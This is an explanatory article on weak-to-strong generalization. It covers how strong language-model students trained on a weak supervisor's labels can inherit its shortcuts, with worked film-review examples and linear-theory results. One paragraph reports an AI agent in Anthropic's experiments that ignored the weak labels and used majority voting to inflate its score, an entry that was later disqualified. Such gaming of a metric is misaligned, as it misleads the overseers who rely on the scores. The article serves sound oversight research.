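# When strong students learn the shortcuts behind a weak supervisor's labels

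## What does it mean for a student to learn its supervisor's shortcut?

Weak-to-strong training teaches a capable machine-learning model a task using labels from a less capable source. A label is the answer that goes with a training example, such as "positive" for a favorable film review or "correct" for a right answer to an exam question. Large language models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, a long first stage of predicting text. A shorter second stage, fine-tuning, adjusts the model until its outputs match a set of labels for a particular task. Accurate labels are expensive, and for some tasks nobody can supply them. Developers then use the labels they can get, which may come from a smaller model, a keyword rule, or a hurried annotator.

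The *weak supervisor* is the less capable source of labels, and the *strong student* is the pretrained model that learns from them. The *target concept* is the property the labels should record, such as whether a review is favorable, and *clean labels* record it correctly. A weak supervisor's labels are often systematically wrong because they depend on a *cue*, a surface feature of the input (such as a keyword or the length of the text) that correlates with the target concept. A *shortcut* is a rule that predicts labels from a cue instead of from the concept. A *heuristic labeler* is a weak supervisor whose labels largely follow one or a few cues.

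On most inputs, the shortcut and the concept give the same label, so we cannot tell from the student's answers there which one it uses. Inputs where their labels differ are called *conflict examples*. A student has learned its supervisor's shortcut to the extent that it gives the shortcut's label on conflict examples it has never seen.

### The experiment and its yardstick

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI established the usual form of this setup in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). People may someday have to supervise models that know more than they do, and to study this problem early, they used a small model in place of the human. They fine-tuned the small model on clean labels and had it label a new set of examples. Then they fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they also fine-tuned a copy of the larger model on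 clean labels. That copy's performance is the ceiling, an estimate of how well the student could do with a perfect supervisor.

Their measure of success is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − supervisor accuracy)

All three accuracies are measured on held-out examples with clean labels. A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would have if trained on clean labels. PGR is negative if the student does worse than the supervisor. On a set of 22 language tasks, Burns and colleagues recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and often more than half with the largest students. When the task was to predict which chatbot reply people prefer, they usually recovered only about 10%.

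Researchers still use PGR. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that two of them spent seven days tuning known methods on a chat-preference task and reached a PGR of 0.23. A team of AI agents then reached 0.97 in five days. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method also scored 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding, but that a trial on a production model gave no statistically significant gain. A PGR is measured for one pair of models on one dataset, and may not hold for others.

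PGR also depends on a ceiling that is only an estimate. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, repeated the experiment with 12 pairs of open models on 15 tasks. The students averaged 75.1% before any training. Compared with that baseline, the supervisors, which had already learned the tasks, scored 4.1 points higher, the weakly trained students 7.4 points higher, and the students trained on clean labels 11.2 points higher. These averages give a PGR of (7.4 − 4.1) / (11.2 − 4.1), or about 0.46. But the supervisors also got some questions right that the clean-label students got wrong, and a student that got right every question that either of them did would gain 14.1 points. With that as the ceiling, the PGR is 0.33.

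### A keyword rule and 1,000 film reviews

Suppose someone sorts film reviews with a one-line rule that labels a review positive if it contains the word "brilliant" and negative otherwise. The rule labels 1,000 reviews, half of them favorable, and gets 800 right. The other 200, the conflict examples, are 100 unfavorable reviews labeled positive ("a brilliant cast with nothing to do") and 100 favorable ones labeled negative ("I went back the next night").

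A large language model now trains on all 1,000 labels and faces a test of 1,000 new reviews with the same make-up. Assume that a copy trained on clean labels gets every test review right, so that the ceiling is 100%. Four students might come out of this:

| What the student learned | Conflict examples on which it follows the keyword | Agreement with the rule | Accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
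| The keyword | 200 of 200 | 100% | 80% | 0 |
| Sentiment | 0 of 200 | 80% | 100% | 1 |
| A mixture | 100 of 200 | 90% | 90% | 0.5 |
| Sentiment, imprecisely | 20 of 200 | 74% | 90% | 0.5 |

The student that learned the keyword reproduces its supervisor's labels, so it is no more accurate than the one-line rule. The student that learned sentiment disagrees with a fifth of those labels and is right each time. The mixed student might weigh the keyword against the general tone of the review. It would then label an obvious rave positive even without the keyword, but also label a lukewarm pan positive if the keyword appears. Its accuracy is 90%, so its PGR is (90 − 80) / (100 − 80), or 0.5. With a ceiling of 95% instead of 100%, the same accuracy would give a PGR of about 0.67.

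The imprecise student does not rely on the keyword. It mislabels 80 of the 800 easy reviews and 20 of the 200 conflict examples, which is 10% of each. It has the same accuracy and PGR as the mixed student, and the two differ only in which examples they get wrong. Behavior on conflict examples therefore matters more than the PGR for judging whether a student has learned the shortcut.

A strong model can reach a high PGR without learning the concept. In Anthropic's math experiments, one agent made no use of the weak teacher's labels. It had found that whichever answer came up most often for a problem tended to be right, and it had the strong model pick that one every time. Anthropic detected such entries, which it could not have done from the score alone, and disqualified them.

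Mixtures also occur outside invented examples. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) studies models that mark names in text and sort them by type. It compares the mistakes of a model fine-tuned on a language model's labels with the labeler's mistakes on the same test set. The labeler had erred at the same spot in 78.9% of cases where the student missed a name, and in 55.1% of cases where the student found a name but gave it the wrong type. Some of this overlap is probably not inherited, since two models can independently get an obscure name wrong. Testing a student trained on clean labels would show how much of the overlap arises without inheritance.

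### How this differs from an ordinary spurious correlation

Most research on shortcuts concerns datasets whose labels are correct. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on test data from the same distribution as the training data but fail on data that differ from it. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Every star was in the top right or bottom left of its image, and every moon was in the top left or bottom right. The network learned to classify by location, and its performance fell to chance when location no longer predicted the shape. Location and shape indicated the same label in every training image, so nothing in the data favored shape. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) similarly notes that even a perfect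 correlation can be spurious.

The correlation between a shortcut and the correct label is usually imperfect, and the exceptions help the model learn the intended feature. The standard example is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by combining bird photographs with backgrounds of water or land. The training set has 4,795 images. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) reports that 184 of them show a landbird on water and 56 show a waterbird on land. A classifier that used only the background would fit 95% of the training labels and get those 240 images wrong. Because the 240 images are labeled correctly, they add to the training loss (the penalty for predictions that don't match the labels) until the model takes the bird into account.

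The exceptions may not push a model away from the shortcut strongly enough. Sagawa and colleagues' standard model reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images but only 60.0% on the worst group. It had fitted the rare training images almost perfectly but had not learned a rule from them that held for new images. Still, the exceptions do discourage the shortcut, and debiasing methods such as *Learning from Failure* (2020) work by giving them more weight. Other authors call them "bias-conflicting" samples. *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* (2022) gives the example of a frog on a beach when most of the training frogs sit in swamps.

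Now suppose a heuristic labeler labels the same bird photographs by background. The 240 exceptions now have the wrong labels, so the background rule fits all 4,795 labels and the bird rule misses 240. The same thing happens with the film reviews. With clean labels, a student that relies on "brilliant" gets 200 training examples wrong, and those errors push it toward a better rule. With the keyword rule's labels, a student that classifies the reviews correctly gets those 200 wrong instead. The conflict examples that would have discouraged reliance on the cue now reinforce it. Collecting more of them from the same labeler, or giving them extra weight, makes the problem worse.

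The shortcut is also hard to notice because the developer lacks clean labels. In Geirhos and colleagues' star-and-moon problem, the experimenter needs new images in which location and shape indicate different categories. The film reviews already include plenty of cases in which the keyword and the sentiment disagree, but those cases have no clean labels. If the developer checks the student against held-out labels from the keyword rule, the student that learned the keyword scores 100% and the student that learned sentiment scores 80%.

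Many real supervisors fall between a pure keyword rule and a careful annotator. A small model trained on Waterbirds will label some conflict examples by the background and others by the bird, and its student receives both kinds of label. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, point out that the bias can enter through the teacher's training data and through the unlabeled examples it later labels.

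### Learning a rule and memorizing mistakes

Two supervisors can both be 80% accurate and still err on completely different inputs. The pattern of inputs on which a supervisor errs is its *error structure*. An annotator might understand film reviews but be tired and mislabel 200 of the 1,000 at random. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) calls this random error, which pushes the labels in no consistent direction. The keyword rule's mistakes are systematic error because they depart from the intended concept in a predictable way.

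A student can reproduce the tired annotator's mistakes only by memorizing them one review at a time. Memorizing them doesn't help it predict the next mistake, so on new reviews it has little to go on except sentiment. But it can reproduce all 200 of the keyword rule's mistakes by checking for one word, and the same check will keep producing mistakes on every later batch of reviews. A student that agrees with wrong labels on the training set could therefore have either memorized them or learned a rule. If it also agrees with the supervisor's mistakes on new examples, more often than its own errors would explain, that suggests it learned a rule.

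Burns and colleagues saw something closer to rule learning. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell, well before the end of the first pass through the training data. The student had not seen any example twice, so it was learning a general pattern in the supervisor's errors rather than overfitting to repeated examples.

Earlier work on noisy labels found that patterned errors hurt models much more than scattered ones. *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* (2022) reports that BERT, an early pretrained language model, lost only about 10% in test accuracy when experimenters artificially made 70% of the labels wrong. With labels from weak supervision, half of them wrong, the loss reached 35%. The comparison is loose, because the artificial errors were in the English datasets AG-News and IMDB, while the large loss was in Hausa, a language for which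 BERT may have had less to draw on. But *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) cites a similar gap in NoiseBench, a benchmark for marking names in text, where real labeling errors were considerably harder for models than simulated ones.

There is also a mathematical reason not to judge supervisors by accuracy alone. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) study a simplified student that can represent only certain patterns and fits them by least squares. The student inherits the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest, so its final error is its error with clean labels plus whatever it inherits. In one of their examples, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in each of two worlds, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The result does not carry over directly to fine-tuned language models, which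 are not linear. But Burns and colleagues found the same dependence on the kind of error in practice when they held the error rate fixed and varied only which labels were wrong.

### Imitation or elicitation

Burns and colleagues began with two opposing expectations about what a strong student would do.

The student may learn to imitate its supervisor, because fine-tuning rewards agreement with the labels even when they are wrong. "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" notes that with unlimited data, fitting the weak labels should lead to perfect imitation and a performance gap recovered (PGR) of zero. The film reviews illustrate this, since the keyword rule fits every training label and sentiment fits only 80% of them.

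The other expectation is that the labels will elicit what the student already knows. A large language model has read many reviews in pretraining and can represent sentiment before it sees any labels from the keyword rule. The labels only have to indicate which of the many things it knows about a text it should report, and labels that are right 80% of the time may be good enough for that. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) proves a version of this idea for a simplified training process, in which the student acquires the feature for the target task while keeping what it learned in pretraining for other tasks.

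The disagreement is about what the student finds first and where training stops. Fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model in which some features are more accessible than others, a property known as *salience*, and a short run doesn't search all possible rules for the best fit. One way to estimate salience is with a *linear probe*, a linear classifier trained on the model's internal activations. If the probe can detect sentiment, the model represents sentiment in an accessible form. Salience is the main reason to hope the elicitation view is right, but it doesn't automatically favor the concept, because a language model can also represent the presence of the word "brilliant" very easily.

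In experiments with small models as supervisors, students both imitate the supervisor and draw on what they already know. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they had copied some of the mistakes. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones. Goel and colleagues compared a weakly trained student with one trained on clean labels. On test questions that the supervisor got wrong and the clean-label student got right, the weakly trained student answered 71.9% correctly, which they credit to elicitation. On questions that the supervisor got right and the clean-label student got wrong, it answered 42.2% correctly, which they credit to knowledge from the supervisor. Imitation is therefore not always a fault, since the supervisor may know something that the student does not.

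Burns and colleagues warn that their setup may make the elicitation view look stronger than it is. A small model's mistakes are idiosyncratic, and a larger model may have trouble reproducing them even when trained on them. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, including where people go wrong, so human mistakes may be much easier for them to copy, and a keyword rule is easier still.

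## When should we expect a student to prefer the shortcut to the concept?

Two kinds of theory describe how a student's tendency to imitate its supervisor balances against what it already knows. In Bayesian theory, explanations compete on their prior plausibility and their fit to the data. The theory of linear students examines which of a supervisor's errors a student can reproduce with the features it has. In both, a student trained without limit on labels from a keyword rule learns the keyword rule, so much depends on what stops training before that point.

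### Fit against prior

We compare only two explanations of the film-review labels: the supervisor goes by the keyword, or it goes by sentiment and errs at random on 20% of reviews. A Bayesian learner starts with prior odds, which are the probability of the first explanation divided by that of the second before any labels arrive. Each label then multiplies the odds by its probability under the first explanation divided by its probability under the second. Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the evidence is then measured in *nats*.

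The keyword explanation gives every label a probability of 1. The sentiment explanation gives a label a probability of 0.8 if it matches the sentiment and 0.2 if it does not. An ordinary review therefore favors the keyword by ln(1/0.8), or 0.223 nats, and a conflict example favors it by ln(1/0.2), or 1.609 nats. The average is

0.8 × 0.223 + 0.2 × 1.609 = 0.50 nats per example.

Suppose pretraining has left the student with odds of a million to one in favor of sentiment, which is ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats. Each labeled review supplies an average of 0.50 nats against sentiment, so on average 28 reviews (13.8 / 0.50 = 27.6), including five or six conflict examples, are enough to overturn those odds. The full set of 1,000 reviews supplies 500 nats, so sentiment would need prior odds of about 10^217 to one to remain the favored explanation.

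Most cues predict a supervisor's labels less reliably than this. If a cue correctly predicts a share q of the labels, its average log-probability per label is q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q). For q = 0.85 this is −0.423, against −0.500 for the concept, so each example favors the cue by only 0.078 nats on average. The same prior for the concept then outweighs the evidence for the cue until the student has seen about 178 examples.

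| Share of labels the cue predicts | Average evidence for the cue over a concept that predicts 80% | Examples needed to overturn million-to-one odds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.500 nats | 28 |
| 95% | 0.302 nats | 46 |
| 90% | 0.175 nats | 79 |
| 85% | 0.078 nats | 178 |
| 80% | 0 | No number is enough |

Stronger priors do not help much, because evidence grows in proportion to the number of examples, while the prior contributes only its logarithm. Odds of a billion to one would raise the 28 examples to 42 and the 178 to 267. It matters far more whether the cue or the concept better predicts the supervisor's labels. With the equally accurate annotator who errs at random, the keyword would match only 68% of the labels (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and each example would favor sentiment by about 0.13 nats.

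The calculation assumes that the student can represent the supervisor's rule, which is a safe assumption for a keyword but less safe for a small model's idiosyncratic mistakes. A larger model can represent more rules in total and still be unable to represent the particular mixture its supervisor uses. In that case, "sentiment, with some random errors" may remain the student's best available explanation no matter how many labels it sees.

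A Bayesian learner could also protect its prior by giving unreliable labels less weight. Halving the weight of every label only delays the reversal from 28 examples to 56. Preventing the reversal requires capping the labels' total weight. If the cap is 20 full observations, the labels supply at most 10 nats of evidence, and sentiment keeps odds of about 45 to one. But the cap also limits what the student can learn from correct labels, and ordinary fine-tuning has no such cap.

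### Why gradient training need not behave this way

Fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters in many small steps, each in a direction that reduces the loss, rather than comparing complete explanations. Features that reduce the loss quickly come to dominate early, so salience works more like an early advantage in training than like prior odds.

A two-feature version of the film reviews shows the difference. Score sentiment as +1 or −1, score the keyword the same way, and let the student predict a × sentiment + b × keyword. Both weights start at zero, and training minimizes the squared difference from the keyword rule's labels. The two features agree on 80% of reviews, which gives them a correlation of 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6. Now assume that sentiment is the more salient feature, with ten times the keyword's variance in the student's representation. Its weight then responds ten times as fast,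 and for small steps the training follows

da/dt = 10 × (0.6 − a − 0.6b)

db/dt = 1 − 0.6a − b.

One unit of time is how long the keyword's weight would take to get 63% of the way to its final value if the keyword were the only feature.

| Training time | Weight on sentiment (a) | Weight on keyword (b) | Rule followed on conflict examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.08 | Sentiment |
| 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.20 | Sentiment |
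| 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.39 | Tie |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.48 | Keyword |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.85 | Keyword |

The two features have opposite signs on a conflict example, so the feature with the larger weight determines the answer. Until time 0.74, the student classifies every review correctly, even though a fifth of its training labels are wrong. After that, it reproduces the keyword rule, and its accuracy drops to 80%. Real students change more gradually, but Burns and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall in accuracy during the first pass through the data.

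If sentiment's variance is less than 1.67 times the keyword's, the student relies more on the keyword from the start, and no stopping time helps. Above a ratio of about ten, making sentiment more salient hardly lengthens the period in which the student follows it. That period ends once the student has had time to learn the keyword, and how long that takes depends on the keyword's own salience.

### What a linear student inherits

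If training continues, the two-feature student ends with a weight of 0 on sentiment and 1 on the keyword. Li and Cai derive the general result for linear students, which keep their features fixed and learn only the weights. Such a student can produce any weighted sum of its features, and the set of these sums is its *span*. When it is fully trained with squared loss on unlimited inputs, it learns the function in its span closest to the supervisor's labels.

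Write f for the target, e for the supervisor's error, and g = f + e for its labels. Let P be the projection onto the student's span, which keeps the part of a function that the student can represent, and let Q = I − P keep the rest. The notation ‖h‖² stands for the average of h² over all inputs. Training on the supervisor's labels produces the student

Pg = Pf + Pe.

Since f = Pf + Qf, the student's error is

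Pg − f = Pe − Qf.

One of these terms lies inside the span and the other is perpendicular to it, so their squares add with no cross term. The student's risk, meaning its average squared error, is therefore

student risk = ‖Qf‖² + ‖Pe‖².

The first term is the student's error with clean labels, and the second is the part of the supervisor's error that the student reproduces. The supervisor's risk is ‖Pe‖² + ‖Qe‖², so the student improves on it by ‖Qe‖² − ‖Qf‖². The student does better if the error it filters out, ‖Qe‖², is larger than the part of the target it cannot express, ‖Qf‖².

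This accounts for Li and Cai's two worlds, in which the supervisors' risk is 5 but the student's is 3 or 6. The supervisors' error has two perpendicular components, with average squares of 4 and 1, one inside the student's span and the other outside. The part of the target outside the span has an average square of 2. The student's risk is therefore 2 + 1 = 3 when the smaller error component is inside the span, and 2 + 4 = 6 when the larger one is.

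The formula also applies to the film reviews. The keyword rule gives +1 instead of −1, or the reverse, on a fifth of them. Each error has size 2, so the rule's risk is 0.2 × 2² = 0.8.

| Features in the student's span | What it outputs | Risk | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment only | 0.6 × sentiment | 0.16 | 100% |
| Keyword only | The keyword | 0.80 | 80% |
| Both | The keyword | 0.80 | 80% |

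A student that can represent both sentiment and the keyword does no better than one that can represent only the keyword. It doesn't use sentiment, since the keyword already accounts for every label. A student that can represent only sentiment succeeds because it can't represent the keyword and so can't copy its supervisor.

The table also shows that, under squared loss, a higher risk in one of these theorems need not mean more wrong answers. The sentiment-only student has a risk of 0.16 but makes no classification errors, because its scores are too small but always have the right sign.

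The formula splits into two terms only when the student fits its labels as closely as its span allows. Early stopping or a penalty on large weights shrinks the student's outputs, and Li and Cai show that this adds a cross term. In their simplest example, the target is always 1 and the student learns half of whatever value it receives. Clean labels give it an output of 0.5 and a risk of 0.25, while a supervisor that wrongly answers 2 gives it an output of 1 and a risk of 0. The supervisor's exaggeration cancels the shrinkage, so a student trained on the supervisor's labels can do better than one trained on clean labels.

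Li and Cai also ranked a simulated collection of supervisors by accuracy and by value to the student. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.70 when the errors were spread evenly across directions but only 0.34 when they had structure. All their experiments are synthetic, so we don't know how often accuracy misleads in practice. A developer can't settle the matter with unlabeled data either, no matter how much is available.

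### Disagreement as a measure of improvement

An earlier result relates the student's improvement to something that a developer can measure. In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur define the *misfit* as the student's average squared disagreement with its supervisor's labels. They prove that

student risk ≤ supervisor risk − misfit.

Under the theorem, the student improves on its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. The theorem requires squared loss, a student that can represent the target exactly, and a convex set of possible students, meaning that the average of any two members is also a member. Linear students meet the convexity condition.

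The proof is geometric. The trained student is the point in the student's set closest to the supervisor, and the target also lies in that set. In the triangle joining supervisor, student and target, the angle at the student must be at least 90 degrees, because otherwise a small step toward the target would bring the student closer to the supervisor. The squared distance from supervisor to target is therefore at least the sum of the other two squared distances, which is the inequality. For a linear student the angle is exactly 90 degrees, so the gain equals the misfit. In Li and Cai's notation both are ‖Qe‖².

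For the film reviews, the sentiment-only student has a misfit of 0.64 and improves on the keyword rule by 0.8 − 0.16, which is also 0.64. The student with both features has a misfit of zero and does not improve on the rule. But disagreement with the supervisor is a good sign only if the student can represent the target. A student with no useful features always outputs zero. Its misfit is 1, the largest of all, and its risk is also 1, worse than the supervisor's 0.8.

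Charikar and colleagues extend the theorem to finite samples and to students that can only approximate the target, which adds error terms that shrink as the data and the student improve. In one experiment, they used a random five-layer network to define the target representation, a two-layer network as the weak model and an eight-layer network as the strong one. The measured gains closely followed the misfit, and experiments on molecular and language data gave similar results. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the relation to other losses, including the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares predicted probabilities and suits classification better than the squared loss does.

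Charikar and colleagues conclude that developers might look for weak models whose labels their students fit badly. A keyword rule is the opposite kind of supervisor, because a language model can fit it almost perfectly.

### What regularization and bottlenecks can filter out

A student's training, as well as its span, can keep it from copying errors. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 study students that could represent every error but whose training limits them through a penalty on large weights, early stopping, or a shortage of data.

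*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) analyzes ridge regression, which adds λ times the squared size of the weights to the average loss as a penalty. The teacher learns from noisy labels, and its best λ is the noise variance times the number of features per training example, or 0.25 for 500 features, 2,000 examples and a noise variance of 1. If the teacher uses that λ or a larger one, a student that also uses ridge regression can never beat it. If the teacher uses a smaller λ, it fits some of the noise, and a student with a suitable λ can remove part of that noise.

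They then give the student a direction learned in pretraining, with a much lighter penalty along it. This is the closest the linear theory comes to a prior for the concept. The benefit grows with the square of the correlation between that direction and the target. In simulations with a well-tuned teacher, a student with a poorly aligned direction never beat the teacher, while a student with a well-aligned direction did so over a range of penalties.

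The same device can keep the two-feature student from following the keyword. If the penalty is λ on the keyword's weight and a tenth of that on sentiment's, as ten times the variance would imply, the fully trained student follows sentiment on conflict examples whenever λ is above 1.28, however many labels it is trained on. The number of labels doesn't matter because the penalty applies to the average loss, whereas the influence of Bayesian prior odds fades as labels accumulate. The penalty also makes the student less confident. With λ = 2, the weights are 0.37 for sentiment and 0.26 for the keyword, so the student's score on a conflict example is only 0.11 in sentiment's favor.

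Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study early stopping in *What Makes a Strong Model?*. Their student makes one pass through the data with stochastic gradient descent and learns high-variance directions before low-variance ones. It inherits the teacher's error in full in the directions it has already learned and suppresses most of the error in the rest. Stopping too early leaves part of the target unlearned, and stopping too late lets in more of the teacher's noise, so the best stopping point lies in between. Under their assumptions, a student that stops there approaches a PGR of 1 as the teacher's training set grows.

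One of these assumptions is that the teacher can represent the whole target, which a keyword rule cannot do. Wu and colleagues prove separately that if the teacher lacks part of the target that the student could have learned, some of the student's loss will remain however much data it trains on. In the film review example, a teacher that uses only the keyword does best by predicting 0.6 × keyword. A student that fits these predictions has a risk of 0.64, while one trained on clean labels would have reached zero.

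A shortage of data can have the same effect as early stopping. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies a teacher and student that use the same linear features and the same training rule, with no penalty or early stopping. If the student trains on at least as many teacher labels as there are features, it copies the teacher exactly. With fewer labels, it can retain only part of what the teacher learned, and that part may contain more signal than noise. In one simulation with 400 features, the student did worse than its teacher with fewer than about 38 labels and better with more, but the gain faded as the number of labels approached 400.

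Zeinalpour and Najafi also study students with more features than their teacher. In one configuration, the inputs have 400 dimensions, the teacher has 16 features and the student has 320. Their formulas predict that the student beats the teacher with roughly 45 to 143 labels, loses its advantage beyond that, and regains it above about 650, where its limited width filters the errors instead. If both the width and the number of labels exceed 400, the student again becomes a copy of the teacher. They call the scarcer resource the active bottleneck. For the student to beat the teacher, this bottleneck must be neither too tight nor too loose, while more of the other resource mostly does no harm. They point to experiments on language-model distillation in which adding teacher labels also eventually eliminated the student's advantage.

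The gains can be large where these mechanisms work. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) finds that for certain simple targets the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's. With other targets or stopping times, the improvement is smaller or disappears.

Penalties, early stopping and small samples do little to protect a student from a keyword rule, because they mainly remove errors in directions where the student's features vary little. Much of the error from random mistakes lies in those directions, but a prominent cue has high variance, so a student learns it early. These restraints favor the concept only if it is clearly more salient than the cue. In its review of the theory, *Trust Functions* (2026) similarly reports that students inherit systematic mistakes unless the geometry of the data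 allows them to correct the errors.

Linearity is another limitation, though it is a reasonable starting point. Wu and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning language models behaves approximately like regression on fixed features. But Moniri and Hassani note that Burns and colleagues got considerably larger gains by updating the whole model than by training only its last layer, so a theory with fixed features must leave out something that helps.

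Moniri and Hassani therefore also study small nonlinear networks. Their target is the sum of an easy component, which correlates linearly with the labels, and a hard one, which does not. They compare this to conversation in a new language, where grammar is easy but specific to the task, and logical reasoning is hard but useful everywhere. After one training step, the teacher has learned only the easy component. The student already has the hard component from pretraining, and a single step on the teacher's labels adds the easy one without erasing the hard one. They warn that too much training on those labels can make the student forget the hard component. The result depends on the easy component being a true part of the target, whereas a keyword shortcut is easy to learn but misleading.

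### Is a stronger student safer?

The linear theory gives an exact condition for when greater capacity helps. Suppose a student gains one new feature direction u, of unit length and perpendicular to its existing span. Write ⟨f, u⟩ for the amount of the target that lies along u and ⟨e, u⟩ for the amount of the supervisor's error. The decomposition gives

change in student risk = ⟨e, u⟩² − ⟨f, u⟩².

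The new feature helps if it captures more of the target f than of the error e. With clean labels e is zero, so extra capacity never hurts a fully trained student, but with weak labels it can. If the sentiment-only student gains the ability to detect the keyword, ⟨f, u⟩² is 0 and ⟨e, u⟩² is 0.64, so its risk rises from 0.16 to 0.80.

Once a student can represent the whole target, every further feature leaves its risk unchanged or makes it worse. But Burns and colleagues found that larger models resist their supervisors' mistakes. This version of the theory can explain that only if the models still lack the features that reproduce those mistakes. Otherwise the explanation has to come from how they learn. Pretraining on more text may make the concept more salient relative to the cue, so that the student learns it sooner or incurs a smaller penalty for using it. No theorem here proves that scale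 has this effect, and scale could make some cues more salient too.

Whether a student prefers the shortcut probably depends on how hard the cue is to detect. Even a small language model can tell whether a review contains the word "brilliant", so a larger one is no better at copying the keyword rule, and its better representation of sentiment can only help it learn the concept. Burns and colleagues' worry about human mistakes applies to subtler cues, such as how confident the writing sounds, which a small student may treat as noise but a larger one can reproduce.

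## What happens when the supervisor's errors follow a simple rule?

In 2023, Burns and colleagues tested how much the kind of mistake matters. Most of their experiments used a small language model as the supervisor, but in an appendix they built artificial ones. These supervisors had the same error rate but made their errors on different inputs. The students were from the GPT-4 family, which newer models have long since overtaken, so the exact scores are mostly of historical interest. The differences between supervisors are more likely to carry over to newer models.

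### Larger students copied small models' mistakes less

Burns and colleagues measured *agreement*, the share of test inputs on which the student and supervisor give the same answer. They measured it separately on inputs the supervisor got right and inputs it got wrong. Most of their tasks had only two possible answers, so a student that agrees with a wrong supervisor has made the same mistake.

Larger students agreed with the supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller ones. This surprised Burns and colleagues because larger models have more capacity to fit the labels and were trained to do so without early stopping. The trend also appeared when they compared predicted probabilities instead of final answers. They suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited fine-tuning data. Earlier research on distillation, which trains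 one network to reproduce another's outputs, had found a similar difficulty even in networks with plenty of capacity.

Part of the trend may arise because larger students make fewer mistakes of every kind, so they would share fewer with their supervisor even if they had trained on clean labels. Separating this effect from a change in copying requires a student trained on clean labels for comparison. Goel and colleagues had one, but all their students had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, too narrow a range to show how copying changes with size.

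### A supervisor that the student can copy exactly

Small models' mistakes may be hard to copy, so Burns and colleagues also built a supervisor whose mistakes the student could reproduce perfectly. They used SciQ, a set of science questions, each with a proposed answer that the model must judge correct or incorrect. They ran the questions through a mid-sized model, recorded its internal activations as a list of d numbers per question, and trained linear probes on them. The supervisor, M_k, used only the first k numbers, and the student used all d:

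supervisor score = w₁x₁ + … + w_k x_k

student score = v₁x₁ + … + v_d x_d

The student can match the supervisor by copying its first k weights and setting the rest to zero. Each supervisor trained on 10,000 examples with clean labels and then labeled another 13,000 for the student. Burns and colleagues compared these labels with two alternatives.

| Labels the student received | Can it predict the errors? | Result |
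|---|---|---|
| The labels of M_k | Yes | Little improvement on the supervisor |
| Clean labels with random flips, as accurate as those of M_k | No | Accuracy well above that of the labels |
| The labels of M_300 with random flips added | Only the errors of M_300 | Accuracy close to that of M_300 without the flips |

In the first case, the student agreed with the supervisor far more often than the supervisor was right. The match was still imperfect, which Burns and colleagues attribute to the limited data and a light penalty on large weights. The result fits the linear theory of Li and Cai, in which a student inherits the errors it can represent.

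A short calculation shows why random flips do so little harm. Suppose that a share p of the inputs of some type have a positive clean label, and that each label flips with probability η. The share of positive labels the student sees is then

p′ = (1 − η)p + η(1 − p),

which rearranges to

p′ − ½ = (1 − 2η)(p − ½).

If the flip rate η is below one half, p′ and p lie on the same side of one half, so the best guess for that type of input does not change. The flips only weaken the signal, so the student needs more examples to find the same rule. With 20% of labels flipped, the signal is 60% of its original strength.

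In the mixed case, the same calculation applies to M_300's labels instead of the clean labels. Averaging removes the random flips and leaves the student with M_300's rule, including its mistakes. Suppose M_300 is 75% accurate, the experimenter flips 20% of its labels, and a student trained on clean labels would reach 85%. The resulting labels are right 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65% of the time. A student that learns M_300's rule scores 75%, so its PGR is (75 − 65) / (85 − 65) = 0.5, even though it has corrected none of M_300's own mistakes. A real supervisor also makes both scattered and consistent mistakes, so a fairly high PGR may mean only that the student has averaged away the scattered ones.

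For the same reason, a developer can't hide a supervisor's rule by adding noise to its labels. When Burns and colleagues tried this in fine-tuning, the students copied the weak labels less closely, especially early in training, but ended up no more accurate.

### Six labelers with the same accuracy

Burns and colleagues then returned to the language datasets from their main experiments. For each dataset, they flipped clean labels to make other sets of labels with exactly the same error rate as a small model's labels.

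| Labeler | Which labels are wrong |
|---|---|
| Small model | Those that the small model gets wrong |
| Random | A random selection |
| Longest | Those of the longest inputs, counted in characters |
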